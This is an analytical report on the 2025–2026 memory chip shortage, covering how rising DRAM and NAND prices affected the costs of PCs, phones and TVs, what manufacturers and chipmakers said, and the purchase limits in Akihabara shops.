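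HP's numbers were plausible when it gave them. Channel Dive reported that HP's memory costs had doubled from one quarter to the next and that the company expected them to keep rising. Doubling alone would have raised memory and storage from 15–18% of parts cost to 26–31%, so HP's 35% left room for some further rise. But HP made the estimate before the steep increases of spring 2026. TrendForce's quarterly figures imply that conventional DRAM cost, on average, about 3.6 times its summer 2025 price from October 2025 to September 2026, roughly HP's financial year. Unless HP's contracts protected it from the higher prices, its 35% estimate was probably too low.

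Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, gave much larger increases on 26 February. He said that DRAM prices had risen nearly 5.5 times in six months, to $2.39, and NAND prices four times, according to Asianet Newsable's *Laptop Prices Could Rise Up To 40% In 2026*. The article gives the DRAM price per gigabyte, but that would put the memory in a 16GB laptop at only $38, so Clarke almost certainly meant per gigabit, which is an eighth of a gigabyte. Contract prices rose only about threefold over the same period, so he was probably describing the open market rather than what Dell was paying, since Dell had long-term supply agreements.

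Gartner's estimate that memory would make up 23% of a PC's parts cost contradicts its own price forecast. It forecast that DRAM and SSD prices together would rise by 130% by the end of 2026. From a starting share of 16%, that would take memory to about 30% of the parts cost. For the share to be only 23%, PC makers would have to fit about a third less memory, or the other parts would have to become almost 50% more expensive. Gartner's 23% is also the outlier among the PC estimates, and there is little reason to prefer it.

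#### When processors get dearer too

The assumption that nothing else changes was reasonable in late 2025, but it no longer held for notebooks by early 2026. Processors make up 15–30% of a notebook's parts cost, according to TrendForce, and Intel had raised the prices of its cheaper processors. Circuit boards, batteries and power-management chips also cost more. When other parts rise in price, memory's share of the total rises less, and the second formula underestimates the increase in total cost.

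PC Gamer's *As if PC hardware news couldn't get any gloomier* quotes TrendForce's estimates for a $900 notebook, which count the processor together with the memory. The combined share of the processor, DRAM and SSD would rise from about 45% of parts cost to around 58%, which implies a 31% increase in the total. By the third quarter of 2026, TrendForce put that share at 68%, which implies that the parts would cost 72% more than in early 2025. If the parts originally came to $540, they would now come to about $930, more than the laptop's original retail price. Some of that increase is due to processors rather than memory.

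TrendForce (2026) also estimated that the notebook's retail price could rise by nearly 40% if everyone, including the shop, kept their existing margins. The figure appeared in many headlines, but it was a calculation based on that assumption, not a record of what shops were charging.

### Cheap phones and expensive phones

Memory made up a larger share of parts cost in phones than in TVs or routers even before the worst of the shortage. In December 2025, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) put that share at 15–20% for a mid-range phone and 10–15% for a flagship. Counterpoint estimated the same month that higher DRAM prices had already raised parts cost by about 25% for low-end phones, 15% for mid-range ones and 10% for high-end ones, according to MacTech's *Global smartphone shipments in 2026 predicted to shrink 2.1%* (2025).

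Costs kept rising in the spring. The table combines estimates for three typical phones from Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (March 2026) with the yearly increases that Counterpoint reported in July.

| Phone, by wholesale price | DRAM and storage | Memory's share of parts cost | Rise in parts cost, year to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 6GB + 128GB | 43% in Q1 2026 | 70% |
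| $400–600 | 8GB + 256GB | 25% in Q1 2026, 40% in Q2 | 52% |
| Over $800 | 16GB + 512GB | 41% in Q2 2026 (forecast) | nearly 50% |

Almost all of the 70% increase for cheap phones came from memory. In premium phones, DRAM overtook the processor as the most expensive single part. The flagships in these examples contain nearly three times the DRAM and four times the storage of the cheap phones, which narrows the gap between their cost increases. Buyers of the versions with the most storage could face the largest price increases. Counterpoint estimated that the parts of a 1TB iPhone 18 Pro Max would cost nearly $300 more than those of the equivalent model a year earlier.

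These figures have a wide margin of error. Counterpoint reported that the cost of parts for a low-end phone had risen 25% by December and would rise another 25% in the first quarter of 2026. Phone memory prices then rose by more than 80% in the second quarter. Since memory made up 43% of the parts cost, that adds another 34%. Together, these increases would more than double the cost of parts, but Counterpoint put the full-year increase at 70%. The December and first-quarter estimates may overlap, or the typical low-end phone may have changed.

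Omdia's estimates were higher than Counterpoint's. Its July 2026 press release, *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%*, put memory at nearly 60% of parts cost in phones under $400 in the first quarter, and above 64% in phones under $99. Counterpoint's estimate for its cheap phone in the same quarter was 43%. The two firms divide the market differently, and Omdia may have used prices closer to the open market. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since Counterpoint's 43% becomes about 58% after the second-quarter price rise. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone market falls 4% year-on-year in Q2, driven by memory shortage* (2026) gives Omdia's July figure for high-end phones as more than 30%.

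Carl Pei, chief executive of the phone maker Nothing, said in June that memory made up more than half of a phone's hardware cost (TechSpot, *Nothing CEO warns memory costs now exceed 50% of smartphone's hardware bill*, 2026). In September Raymond van Eck, who runs the repairable-phone maker Fairphone, put the share at almost 60% for phones costing around $400 (Tom's Hardware, *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*). Both men know their own costs, but a company that is raising prices has a reason to stress them.

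Memory's share of the cost of a budget tablet is harder to estimate. TechInsights' *The AI Memory Crisis Is Reshaping the Tablet Market* (2026) described manufacturers raising prices, delaying launches and abandoning the cheap end of the market, but its published summary gives no figure for that share. A cheap tablet uses much the same memory as a cheap phone, but its larger screen and battery probably make memory a somewhat smaller part of the total cost.

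### Why cheap devices suffered most

Memory makes up more of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one because every phone needs a minimum amount to run its software, while the maker can save a great deal on the camera, screen and processor. Memory was a tiny part of a router's cost in 2025, but its price rose sevenfold in nine months because routers use older types of chip that Samsung and Micron were giving up. The price of phone memory roughly tripled over the same period.

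Thin margins did at least as much damage. Suppose a maker sells a cheap phone to shops for $100, with $80 of parts, $15 of other costs and $5 of profit. If the cost of parts rises by 25%, the maker loses $15 on every phone. If another maker sells an expensive phone for $900, with $450 of parts, $250 of other costs and $200 of profit, the same increase still leaves it with a profit of about $88. IDC listed Transsion, Realme, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor among the phone makers whose business depends on thin margins, and expected them to pass on at least part of the cost because they had no alternative.

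These makers often paid more for the memory as well. Apple and Samsung could secure supplies 12 to 24 months ahead, according to IDC. A smaller company might have to pay spot prices. Some phone makers were paying more than four to five times the previous year's price, according to Omdia's Runar Bjorhovde, quoted in Semiconductor Today. Small brands were also at a disadvantage because chipmakers resented those that had "brutally cut prices and slashed orders" during the slump, an employee of one chipmaker told Nikkei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*.

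Bargaining power depended on buying habits as well as size. TrendForce's *The AI Memory Squeeze* (2026), drawing on a column in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, described Japanese makers of TVs and home appliances as reluctant to stockpile. They had relied on trust and steady relationships with suppliers, which helped them less once cloud companies were bidding for the same factories' output.

Shipments in early 2026 followed this pattern. TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026) found that Transsion's shipments fell by 15.8% and Realme's by 13.5%, and linked the declines to phones under $200 and to open-market DRAM prices. Apple's shipments rose by 9%. In the second quarter, both Apple and Samsung shipped more phones than a year earlier. Popal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) at IDC attributed this to early supply deals and to memory's smaller share of the cost of Apple and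 Samsung phones. Apple's strong sales must have had other causes too, but a small brand could not easily have copied either advantage.

### What makers could do about it

When parts become more expensive, a device maker can accept less profit, use less memory or cheaper parts, stop selling the model, or raise its price. Most did more than one of these. Omdia found that Transsion, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Xiaomi had raised prices significantly just to keep a thin margin, while also gradually withdrawing from the cheapest phones.

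#### Accepting less profit

Apple could afford to absorb part of the cost because it had a large gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, said on 29 January 2026 that memory had had a minimal effect on gross margin in the December quarter and would have "a bit more of an impact" in the next, according to Stocktwits' *Laptop Prices Could Rise Up To 40% In 2026*. Apple's forecast of a 48–49% gross margin already took this into account.

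Manufacturers found it harder to absorb the cost as the year went on. Counterpoint expected margins on new flagship phones to be slightly lower than on their 2025 equivalents, even after price rises, and warned that some cheaper models might sell at a loss.

#### Fitting less memory or cheaper parts

Device makers can limit the increase in cost by fitting less memory. If the price of DRAM doubles and a maker goes from 6GB to 4GB, its DRAM cost per device rises by a third instead of doubling. TrendForce expected basic versions of cheap phones to return to 4GB in 2026. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* reported that phone makers were reducing DRAM or switching to QLC storage, a cheaper kind of NAND flash that stores four bits in each cell instead of three.

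Laptop makers had less freedom to cut memory. According to TrendForce, the processor and operating system limited how far they could reduce it in budget notebooks, while many thin, expensive laptops have memory soldered to the main circuit board, so the maker can't simply swap in a smaller module. Microsoft's Copilot+ label, for PCs that run AI features on the device, requires at least 16GB. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026), citing Nikkei, reported that some PC makers instead designed entry-level models with spare memory slots so owners could add more later. Others bought old products from warehouses, removed the memory chips and mounted them on new circuit boards, though only for markets that would tolerate uncertain quality.

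Acer, Asus and HP began using limited amounts of memory from China's ChangXin in their notebooks, according to Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026), which cites Nikkei. They avoided buying too much because that might anger Samsung and SK Hynix. The change of supplier is well documented, but it did not necessarily make the notebooks worse.

Phone makers also cut costs on parts other than memory. Some Chinese brands returned to an older type of OLED screen in certain high-end models, which Omdia estimated would save $3 to $5 per phone. Counterpoint expected the parts of a flagship to cost $100–150 more by the second quarter of 2026, so the cheaper screen would offset at most 5% of the increase. Using the previous generation of processor could save much more, perhaps 30–40% of the processor's cost. Makers of cheap phones could save little this way because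 they already used inexpensive parts. In July Counterpoint reported that mid-range phones with superior processors and cameras were becoming less common. The memory shortage therefore also affected buyers who paid the same price as the year before but got a weaker phone.

#### Dropping the model

By the summer of 2026, some makers had decided that their cheapest phones were not worth selling. *Memory costs slash low-end phone output and pressure PA shipments* (Liu, 2026) reported in July that weaker margins were leading brands to cut production and delay new models. Xiaomi's shipments fell by 26% in the second quarter and Oppo's by 17%, which Engadget's *Global smartphone sales fall by six percent amid memory cost crisis* attributed partly to smaller product ranges and to price increases in certain markets.

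The decline was steepest among phones under $100, of which makers had shipped 173 million in 2025. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) put the fall at almost 60% year over year in the second quarter and described Android makers cutting low-end models. The fall also includes models that stayed on sale but rose above $100, for example from $95 to $110. Some people who would have bought a cheap phone probably kept their old one.

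## What suppliers and device makers said in January 2026

Executives who buy and sell memory chips notice a shortage months before it appears in shipment figures, because they know which orders chipmakers are turning down and which price quotes customers can't afford. In January 2026, many of them discussed the shortage publicly at a trade show, on earnings calls and in interviews. Nearly all of them had a financial interest in what they said. Memory sellers can charge more if buyers expect prices to rise, and phone and PC makers can raise their own prices more easily once customers have heard that memory is scarce.

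The shortage was already known by January 2026. In late 2025 an executive at a Japanese component supplier had told Nikkei Asia that it resembled the pandemic, when "even if you have the money, you can't get the supplies". Statements in January also showed how chipmakers were policing orders, which products they were undersupplying, and how openly the largest device makers would talk about raising prices.

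Input prices for makers of computing and communications equipment rose in December 2025 at their fastest rate since July 2022, according to S&P Global's purchasing managers' index, which is based on regular surveys of companies. The prices these companies charged were also rising faster, but not by as much. The survey covers all their inputs, so memory was only part of the increase.

### Samsung at the CES trade show

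Samsung spoke first. It sells more memory than any other company, and it also makes phones, televisions and home appliances that need memory.

On 5 January Reuters published an interview with T M Roh, the Samsung co-chief executive in charge of those consumer products. Roh said that "no company is immune" to the shortage and did not rule out raising prices, according to the text in LexisNexis' *Samsung to double mobile devices powered by Google's Gemini* (2026). He called some impact "inevitable" but said Samsung was working with partners on longer-term ways to limit it. At a press conference in Las Vegas the same day, just before the CES electronics show opened, he said that more expensive components would affect Samsung's products "in one form or another", as The Asia Business Daily's *Soaring Memory Prices* (2026) reported. That could mean higher prices, less memory in a phone or less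 profit for Samsung.

Wonjin Lee, Samsung's head of global marketing, was more direct. "Prices are going up even as we speak," he told Ahn and Lee (2026) at the show. Bloomberg published the interview on 6 January, US time, in *Samsung warns of price hikes as rising memory costs affect all*. He said Samsung didn't want to pass the burden on to consumers but would reach a point where it had to "actually consider repricing our products". Neither executive named a product, an amount or a date.

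Both men ran the side of Samsung that was paying more for chips, so they weren't just talking up chip prices. But a marketing chief has good reason to prepare customers for higher prices and blame them on a worldwide shortage. Lee was also optimistic about Samsung's prospects for 2026 and expected people to replace their phones to get AI features.

Lee Chung is president of Samsung Display, which sells screens to device makers and gains nothing from expensive memory. On 7 January he told reporters at CES that some companies had "no choice but to raise prices" and that this would hurt sales, according to The Asia Business Daily. He expected device makers with shrinking profits to order fewer screens or demand lower prices for them. His account is more persuasive because the shortage he described was bad for his own business, though a supplier negotiating over screen prices may want sympathy.

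#### BGR's warning about smart TVs

*A Chip Shortage (And Price Jump) Is Coming*, from the consumer technology website BGR, covered the Samsung interview for people shopping for a television. BGR did no interviews of its own for the article and added no evidence to its four sources. It relied on Bloomberg for Wonjin Lee's remarks, Reuters for Samsung's chip prices, the Wall Street Journal for the chipmakers' market share and a Micron press release for the closure of Crucial.

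BGR also became more certain as its article went on, first calling it "possible" that manufacturers would pass on their costs, then calling price increases likely, and finally telling readers that their next TV and computer would "cost a lot more". It didn't estimate how much memory a TV contains or what that memory costs. TrendForce's figures from the same month imply that DRAM had added only 3–5% to the cost of a TV's parts. TechRadar's *Samsung warns of TV price hikes as AI eats all the chips*, which also relied on the Reuters interview, was more careful. It said the effect on TVs would probably be smaller than on PCs and phones, though makers of cheap sets had little room to absorb it because their profit margins were thin.

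### Micron, Intel and a chip distributor

On 16 January Micron broke ground on a $100 billion factory site near Syracuse, New York. Shortly afterwards its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, told Eastland (*Micron says AI-driven memory crunch is 'unprecedented'*, 2026) that HBM was using so much of the industry's capacity that it left "a tremendous shortage for the conventional side of the industry". He expected the shortage to last beyond 2026. He also said that phone and PC makers had begun queuing for chips to be delivered after 2026, which suggests that they didn't expect it to pass quickly either. The shortage helped Micron justify public support as well as high prices. The company had won a $6.2 billion government award towards its American factories and could claim a 35% tax credit during construction.

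Economists outside the chip industry reached a similar view. In *Global memory chip shortages continue to weigh on supply chains* (2026), published on 19 January, Oxford Economics expected the shortages to be especially harmful to makers of electronics, electrical machinery and cars. It also expected the shortages to last several years if AI investment continued.

Reuters published *Surging memory chip prices dim outlook for consumer electronics makers* (2026) three days later. The article included new statements from Intel, which had held its earnings call that day, and from a chip distributor. It also included older remarks by the chief executives of HP, from November 2025, and Raspberry Pi, from December.

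Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that large device makers could still get memory but smaller ones were scrambling: "they are missing the memory, they cannot complete the products". Its finance chief, David Zinsner, warned that memory prices could limit Intel's PC revenue in 2026. Intel had a reason to blame the shortage, since it had just given a forecast below what analysts expected and its shares fell 13% after hours. But it sells processors to PC makers of all sizes and would notice if some of them couldn't finish their machines. Tan's statement is one of the few from January about computers that makers couldn't build, rather than computers that cost more to build.

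Tobey Gonnerman, president of the distributor Fusion Worldwide, said that some products had seen "1,000% price inflation" in two quarters. A 1,000% increase means eleven times the original price. Average contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly tripled between the summer of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so Gonnerman's figure can't describe what most large manufacturers were paying. It may well be accurate for a few scarce chips on the open market. Distributors do their best business with customers who urgently need chips they can't get from the factory, so they see the most extreme prices and profit from them.

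Reuters also cited Counterpoint's estimate that memory prices would rise 40–50% in the first quarter, after a 50% surge the year before. WSJ's *The Global Memory-Chip Shortage Will Cost Us All* had reported the same estimate on 16 January, so the two articles don't independently confirm it. The estimate was too low; TrendForce later put the rise in conventional DRAM contract prices at 93–98%.

### The earnings calls of 29 January

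Samsung and SK Hynix reported results on 29 January. Companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so their statements on earnings calls deserve somewhat more weight than trade show interviews.

Park Joon Deok, who runs DRAM marketing at SK Hynix, told analysts that phone and PC makers were "having difficulties securing memory supplies", according to Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix warn of squeezed chip supplies for PCs, phones* (2026). SK Hynix said some of these customers were planning to ship more cautiously or considering putting less memory in products for price-sensitive buyers. Samsung had prioritized server customers in the previous quarter and planned to increase the share of AI-related products further. It also said its production expansion would remain limited in 2026 and 2027.

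In these statements, the two companies described harm that their own choices had helped to cause. They had little reason to hide it from shareholders. Samsung's profit had tripled, and *Samsung sees acute chip shortage persisting* (Tuoi Tre News) reported a forecast that profit would grow fivefold in the current quarter, to around 35 trillion won. In March, Jun Young-hyun, Samsung's co-chief executive and the head of its chip business, told shareholders to expect "a favourable business environment" because of AI demand and the continuing shortage (Yang and Jin, 2026, *Samsung sees AI driving strong chip demand in 2026, executive says*).

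Executives from Samsung's phone and display businesses were much gloomier on the January call. Cho Seong, from the phone business, predicted a "challenging year". Lee Hun, from the display business, expected 2026 to be harder than any previous year because of weak phone demand and pressure on screen prices, according to The Sunday Guardian.

### Nikkei Asia's report on hoarding

Nikkei Asia published the month's most detailed account by 29 January, based on interviews with people across the supply chain, many of them anonymous. According to TrendForce's 30 January summary of the report, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had each begun to check customers' orders more strictly. They wanted buyers to name their own customers and state how much memory each one needed.

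An executive at one buyer, a supplier of servers and graphics processors, confirmed this to Nikkei, in remarks that Tom's Hardware quoted. The executive said the three chipmakers had asked who would receive the memory, how much they would receive and whether the demand was real. The executive thought the questions were reasonable, because in a shortage "some people will overbook or stockpile more than they need". The checks evidently reached suppliers of AI equipment as well as makers of phones and televisions.

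#### Why chipmakers worried about false demand

Suppose a device maker needs 100,000 chips and fears that no supplier will deliver them. It orders 100,000 from each of the three chipmakers and plans to cancel two of the orders once the first arrives. The chipmakers together see demand for 300,000 chips. If they expand production to meet it, two thirds of the demand disappears just as the new chips become available.

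Overbooking had also deepened the slump that followed the pandemic. Memory sales had fallen by almost a third by the end of 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*.

There were signs of early buying in January 2026 too. Bloomberg reported that Lenovo had been stockpiling memory since the previous year. *Memory crunch accelerates notebook orders, reshapes 2026 demand* (NewMaxx, 2026), a repost of a DigiTimes summary, described PC brands bringing forward their notebook orders, which would keep shipments high through the first quarter. Early orders like these may be genuine, but they make demand look stronger than it is, so shipment figures from early 2026 are a poor guide to how many people were buying laptops.

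Asking for a customer's name would help a chipmaker catch a distributor that wanted more memory than its clients could use. It would do less to catch a buyer that placed the same reasonable order with three suppliers, because each chipmaker knows only its own orders. The three could compare orders, but competitors that share such information risk breaking antitrust law.

Tom's Hardware argued that the checks could hurt some buyers and help others. A manufacturer that couldn't stock up at the current price would have to buy later at a higher one, so its products might become more expensive sooner. But fewer inflated orders would leave more chips for everyone else, including small companies, and might give chipmakers enough confidence to build new factories. There was little sign afterward that small companies benefited. In July, *Memory suppliers push prices higher as Apple and automakers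 face tighter supply* (Huang, 2026) still reported that AI-driven stockpiling and advance bookings had tightened supplies for electronics and car makers. The checks did not end stockpiling, though they may have prevented something worse.

#### Which products Nikkei expected to suffer

Nikkei said entry-level and mid-range goods would probably be hit hardest: TVs, set-top boxes, home routers, budget tablets, smartphones and PCs. It also expected trouble for carmakers, which take longer to approve new components and so can't easily switch to whichever chip is available. The reports of salvaged memory chips and of entry-level PCs with spare memory slots also came from Nikkei. A spare slot reduces the maker's cost, but an owner who later fills it has to pay the shop price for memory.

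Pua Khein-Seng expected NAND flash prices to keep rising sharply through 2026. He was chief executive of Phison Electronics, a Taiwanese company that designs controller chips for NAND. ZeroHedge, a financial website, quoted him as telling Nikkei that TVs would be "seriously affected", that set-top boxes would be "hit very hard" and that makers would ship fewer of them because many could not afford the memory.

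Pua explained his reasoning in a later interview, Free Malaysia Today's *AI boom could drive consumer electronics prices up 50%, warns Phison chief* (2026). Smart TVs, set-top boxes, routers, wearables and some car systems still use older types of memory chip, and he thought it would take two to four years to redesign components and expand production of the older chips. He expected some budget phones to have less memory and storage, and suggested that phone brands might bring back memory card slots. He also said retail prices of TVs, smartphones and laptops could rise by 30–50%.

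Pua's warning about set-top boxes is plausible, because they contain similar memory to routers, whose parts had become at least a fifth more expensive. His figure for televisions is implausible. If DRAM was originally 3% of the cost of a TV's parts, its price would have to rise to eleven times the original to raise that cost by 30%, and the DDR4 used in 4K TVs had slightly more than quadrupled in price by then. In *Rising memory prices threaten consumer electronics growth*, Kuo and Hsiao also thought that phones and notebooks faced the most difficulty and that TVs faced less. Many TV makers earn so little on each set that even a small cost increase can hurt them, which may be what Pua had in mind when he spoke to Nikkei.

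Phison benefited from the shortage. At CES it used the scarcity of DRAM to promote a product for AI PCs (Han and Chen, 2026, *CES 2026*). In the same month as the Nikkei report, Pua said that large server customers had asked Phison for help securing supplies, which gave it a way into the American server market, according to a DigiTimes summary (NewMaxx, 2026, *NAND shortages help Phison to enter US server supply chain*). His statement that consumer electronics makers couldn't afford NAND also explains why Phison was looking for richer customers. By June, Taiwan's memory chip designers, including Phison, were heading for a 245% jump in revenue (Han, 2026, *Taiwan memory chip designers set for 245% revenue jump*).

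### How the stories changed as other sites repeated them

Several websites exaggerated these reports or got them wrong. The examples below come from BGR, Slashdot's *Samsung Co-CEO Says Soaring Memory Chip Prices Will 'Inevitably' Impact Smartphone Costs* (2026), Wallstreetcn's *"Money can't buy"! Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix join forces* (2026), ITdaily's *Memory manufacturers to ban hoarding in an attempt to stabilize the market*, and a ZeroHedge article of 29 January. Climateer Investing's blog post *Memory* (2026) copied part of the ZeroHedge article.

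| First report | Later version |
|---|---|
| T M Roh said some impact was inevitable and didn't rule out price rises | Slashdot: price increases are "inevitable" |
| Wonjin Lee said Samsung would have to consider new prices | BGR: expect increases across Samsung's products and the whole industry |
| Three companies make over 90% of memory chips | BGR: over 90% of "global chip production" |
| Each of three chipmakers was checking its customers' orders | Wallstreetcn: they "join forces"; ITdaily: "joint action" to prohibit hoarding |
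| Phones and PCs were short of conventional memory | ZeroHedge: they depend on HBM |

The Wall Street Journal applied the original 90% figure to both working memory (DRAM) and storage chips (NAND), but it fits DRAM better because Japan's Kioxia is also a major producer of NAND.

The difference between separate checks and joint action matters legally. Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to fix DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002. An agreement among the three largest chipmakers about whom to supply would therefore be much more significant than three companies asking similar questions, but Nikkei had not reported such an agreement. On 17 February, Tom's Hardware amended the introduction to its article to clarify that the companies were acting independently. By July, Yu (2026) was covering the price increases as an antitrust issue in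 *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain*.

ZeroHedge's mistake about HBM spread widely, although the evidence it cited contradicted the claim. It illustrated the supposed HBM shortage with the price of a Crucial DDR5 kit, which is ordinary PC memory. *The AI Memory Crunch Is Coming for Your Wallet* (Lee, 2026), a Bloomberg column it quoted, referred to a shortage of "memory chips", not HBM. ZeroHedge was right that data centres were taking much more of the world's memory. Servers accounted for 60–70% of demand, up from around 30% before the AI boom, according to Jefferies analysts cited by Fortune in May. But the distinction between HBM and ordinary memory matters for predicting prices, since a phone maker would gain nothing directly from more HBM and might lose if chipmakers used more wafers to produce it.

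ZeroHedge quoted one executive at a Japanese component supplier advising people to buy electronics at once, but its headline attributed the advice to "industry insiders."

TrendForce's summary was accurate but easy to misread because it combined Nikkei's reporting with other material. The figures on TV costs and notebook shipments were TrendForce's own. The Korean newspaper Hankyung reported that Samsung's DRAM stocks had fallen to about six weeks' supply, roughly half the usual level. Later articles that attributed all of this to Nikkei overstated the scope of its investigation.

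### How the January predictions turned out

The chipmakers had a reason to exaggerate how long the shortage would last, but by late 2026 their warnings about DRAM looked sound. Wang (2026) reported in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* that in November a Japanese electronics distributor stopped accepting new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones. DRAM contract prices were still rising that month.

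Samsung's phone business was too optimistic. Cho expected worldwide smartphone shipments to be flat in 2026, with some risk of a decline because of memory prices, but IDC later forecast a fall of 16.7%, the largest on record. Samsung had little reason to predict a collapse in its own market, and Cho spoke before the steepest increases in phone memory prices.

Pua was right about NAND for most of the year, though prices rose much more slowly after the second quarter. In November he predicted that AI demand would surge again after the Lunar New Year and tighten supplies. Phison had already secured more than 70% of the NAND it wanted for 2027, according to *Phison locks in 70% of its 2027 NAND supply* (Han, 2026). It therefore stood to lose if prices dropped. TrendForce, by contrast, expected NAND prices to weaken in 2027.

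## Purchase limits in Japanese shops

Some shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, were limiting how much memory and storage a customer could buy two months before Samsung's executives warned in Las Vegas of higher prices. According to a sign outside the PC shop Ark, each customer could buy at most eight products from 1 November 2025, counting hard drives, SSDs and memory together. The limits drew international attention on 3 December, when Reuters reported that Japanese shops were restricting sales of hard-disk drives.

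Tom's Hardware's *Japanese PC shops limit SSD, HDD, and RAM purchases to prevent hoarding* relayed an early November report from the Japanese trade site Akiba PC Hotline. One shop, probably Ark, allowed eight items per group of customers. Another set stricter limits but let people buying a whole PC negotiate for more. On 8 November the retailer PC Ones announced on X that it had capped purchases of some memory and was asking customers not to buy certain models separately. PC Gamer's *A Japanese retailer is now restricting PC memory purchases* (2025) reported that most desktop memory on the retailer's website was on back order.

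| Shop | Date | Products | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ark | From 1 November 2025 | Hard drives, SSDs and memory | Eight items in total |
| Unnamed Akihabara shop | Early November | Drives and memory | Two drives or laptop memory modules, and up to four pieces of memory |
| PC Ones | By 8 November | Some memory | One per customer for the few kits in stock |
| Tsukumo eX. | Late December | Graphics cards with a lot of memory | One |

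Ark's limit would hardly have affected someone building a home PC, who might need one memory kit and two drives, but it would have stopped a trader from buying all the stock. PC Ones set a much tighter limit, under which a customer could not buy two matching kits to fill a PC's four memory slots.

It is unclear whether the limits on memory and hard drives were still in force in January 2026. The reports from that month concern graphics cards, which carry their own DRAM. In late December, Tsukumo eX., a large Akihabara store, began limiting buyers to one GeForce RTX 5060 Ti with 16GB of memory or a better card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Some Japanese shops start rationing GPUs*. The limit also applied to AMD's Radeon RX 9000 series. *GPU crisis hits Japan*, a trade report from January, described a looser December limit of one of each model per group of customers. At one Akihabara shop,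 cards sold almost as soon as they arrived, though staff in the district saw little panic buying.

A purchase limit shows that a shop expected demand to exceed its supply at the listed price, but it doesn't prove that the shelves were empty. Akihabara shops also limited hard-drive purchases in spring 2021, when people were buying large drives to mine cryptocurrency. Tawashi (2021) reported that May that the bulk buying had calmed down and stock was unlikely to run out, but the limits were still in place. By then, news of the shortage had sent ordinary customers to the shops to buy large drives early. The evidence from late 2025 is stronger because it includes more than purchase limits. About a third of products were sold out at some Akihabara shops Reuters visited, and distributors had suspended deliveries of certain items.

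### Why shops rationed hard drives

A hard drive stores data on spinning magnetic disks, so it needs very little DRAM or NAND flash. Hard drives were scarce mainly because data centres were buying them too. TechRadar's *We're pretty much sold out for calendar 2026* explained that hard drives are the cheapest way to keep very large amounts of data, such as text scraped from the web, backups and records of AI models' output. According to TrendForce's *WD's 2026 Production Fully Booked* (2026), Kris Sennesael, finance chief of the drive maker Western Digital, told Barron's that much of the new data from running AI models would be stored on hard drives.

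TechRadar's *Building your dream PC is about to take longer and cost more* reported in November 2025 that shops had fewer consumer models because manufacturers gave priority to the large drives that AI servers use. Early in 2026, Western Digital's chief executive, Irving Tan, told investors that the company was "pretty much sold out for calendar 2026" and had firm orders from its seven largest customers. It had also signed some long-term agreements for 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Western Digital is already sold out of hard drives*. Its quarterly revenue had risen 25% in a year to $3.02 billion, and TechSpot (2026) reported that it now did most of its business with AI data-centre companies.

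Tan spoke about three months after Ark introduced its limit, so his statement can't establish what was happening to Ark's deliveries on 1 November. A manufacturer that has sold out can also still supply shops, because distributors order in advance too. But a distributor that wanted extra drives in 2026 would have found few left. Akihabara's hard-drive limits are therefore good evidence that AI companies were competing with consumers for storage, but not of a memory-chip shortage.

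On 14 and 15 December 2024, Tsukumo held a prize draw in Akihabara to promote drives from Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba, with a wireless game controller as the top prize, according to its flyer (Tsukumo, 2024). Less than a year later, other shops in the district were limiting how many drives customers could buy.

### Akihabara prices and second-hand parts

The shops limited purchases and also raised their prices. In mid-October 2025, a 32GB DDR5 memory kit cost around ¥17,000 in Akihabara. In early December, Reuters reported that the price had risen to over ¥47,000, about 2.8 times as much. The price of 128GB kits had more than doubled to around ¥180,000.

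National sales data show a slower rise at first. The research firm BCN collects actual sales from Japanese electronics chains and online shops, and calculates what buyers paid per gigabyte:

| | DDR5 price per GB | Cost of 32GB at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Akihabara, mid-October 2025 | about ¥530 | ¥17,000 |
| Japan, before November 2025 | about ¥500 | ¥16,000 |
| Japan, November 2025 | about ¥700 | ¥22,400 |
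| Akihabara, early December 2025 | over ¥1,470 | over ¥47,000 |
| Japan, February 2026 | ¥1,887 | about ¥60,400 |

The two sources give similar prices for the period before the surge but very different ones for late 2025, partly because BCN's November figure averages a month in which prices were climbing quickly. Some shops in the national sample were also probably still selling older stock, and the Akihabara price was for a type of kit popular with gamers. By February the national average had passed Akihabara's December price, so the increases in the early Tokyo reports were not limited to a few shops overcharging enthusiasts.

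SSD prices began to rise at the same time. BCN's average price for the most common type of internal SSD stayed between ¥10 and ¥11 per gigabyte from May 2025 until November, then rose into the ¥20s.

Higher prices and empty shelves sent some customers to the second-hand market. Roman Yamashita, who owns the used-parts shop iCON in Akihabara, told Reuters that business was booming. Used machines then became scarce too. On 7 January 2026 Sofmap Gaming, another Akihabara shop, wrote on X that it had run out of even second-hand gaming PCs and asked customers to sell it their old ones, as Kotaku's *AI-Fueled PC Gaming Crisis Has One Store Begging For People's Old Rigs* (2026) reported. The shop said it would also take laptops and ordinary office PCs, and that it was paying fairly high prices. The post was partly an advertisement, but a shop with plenty of used PCs would have had little reason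 to offer high prices for them.

### Why shops didn't rely on higher prices alone

Raising prices is a poor substitute for purchase limits when everyone expects prices to keep rising. In a simple economic model, a shop that runs short raises its price until demand matches its stock, so it needs no limit. But someone who expects a ¥30,000 kit to cost ¥47,000 next month will still want to buy ten at ¥35,000. To deter that buyer, the shop would have to charge next month's price today, to its ordinary customers as well.

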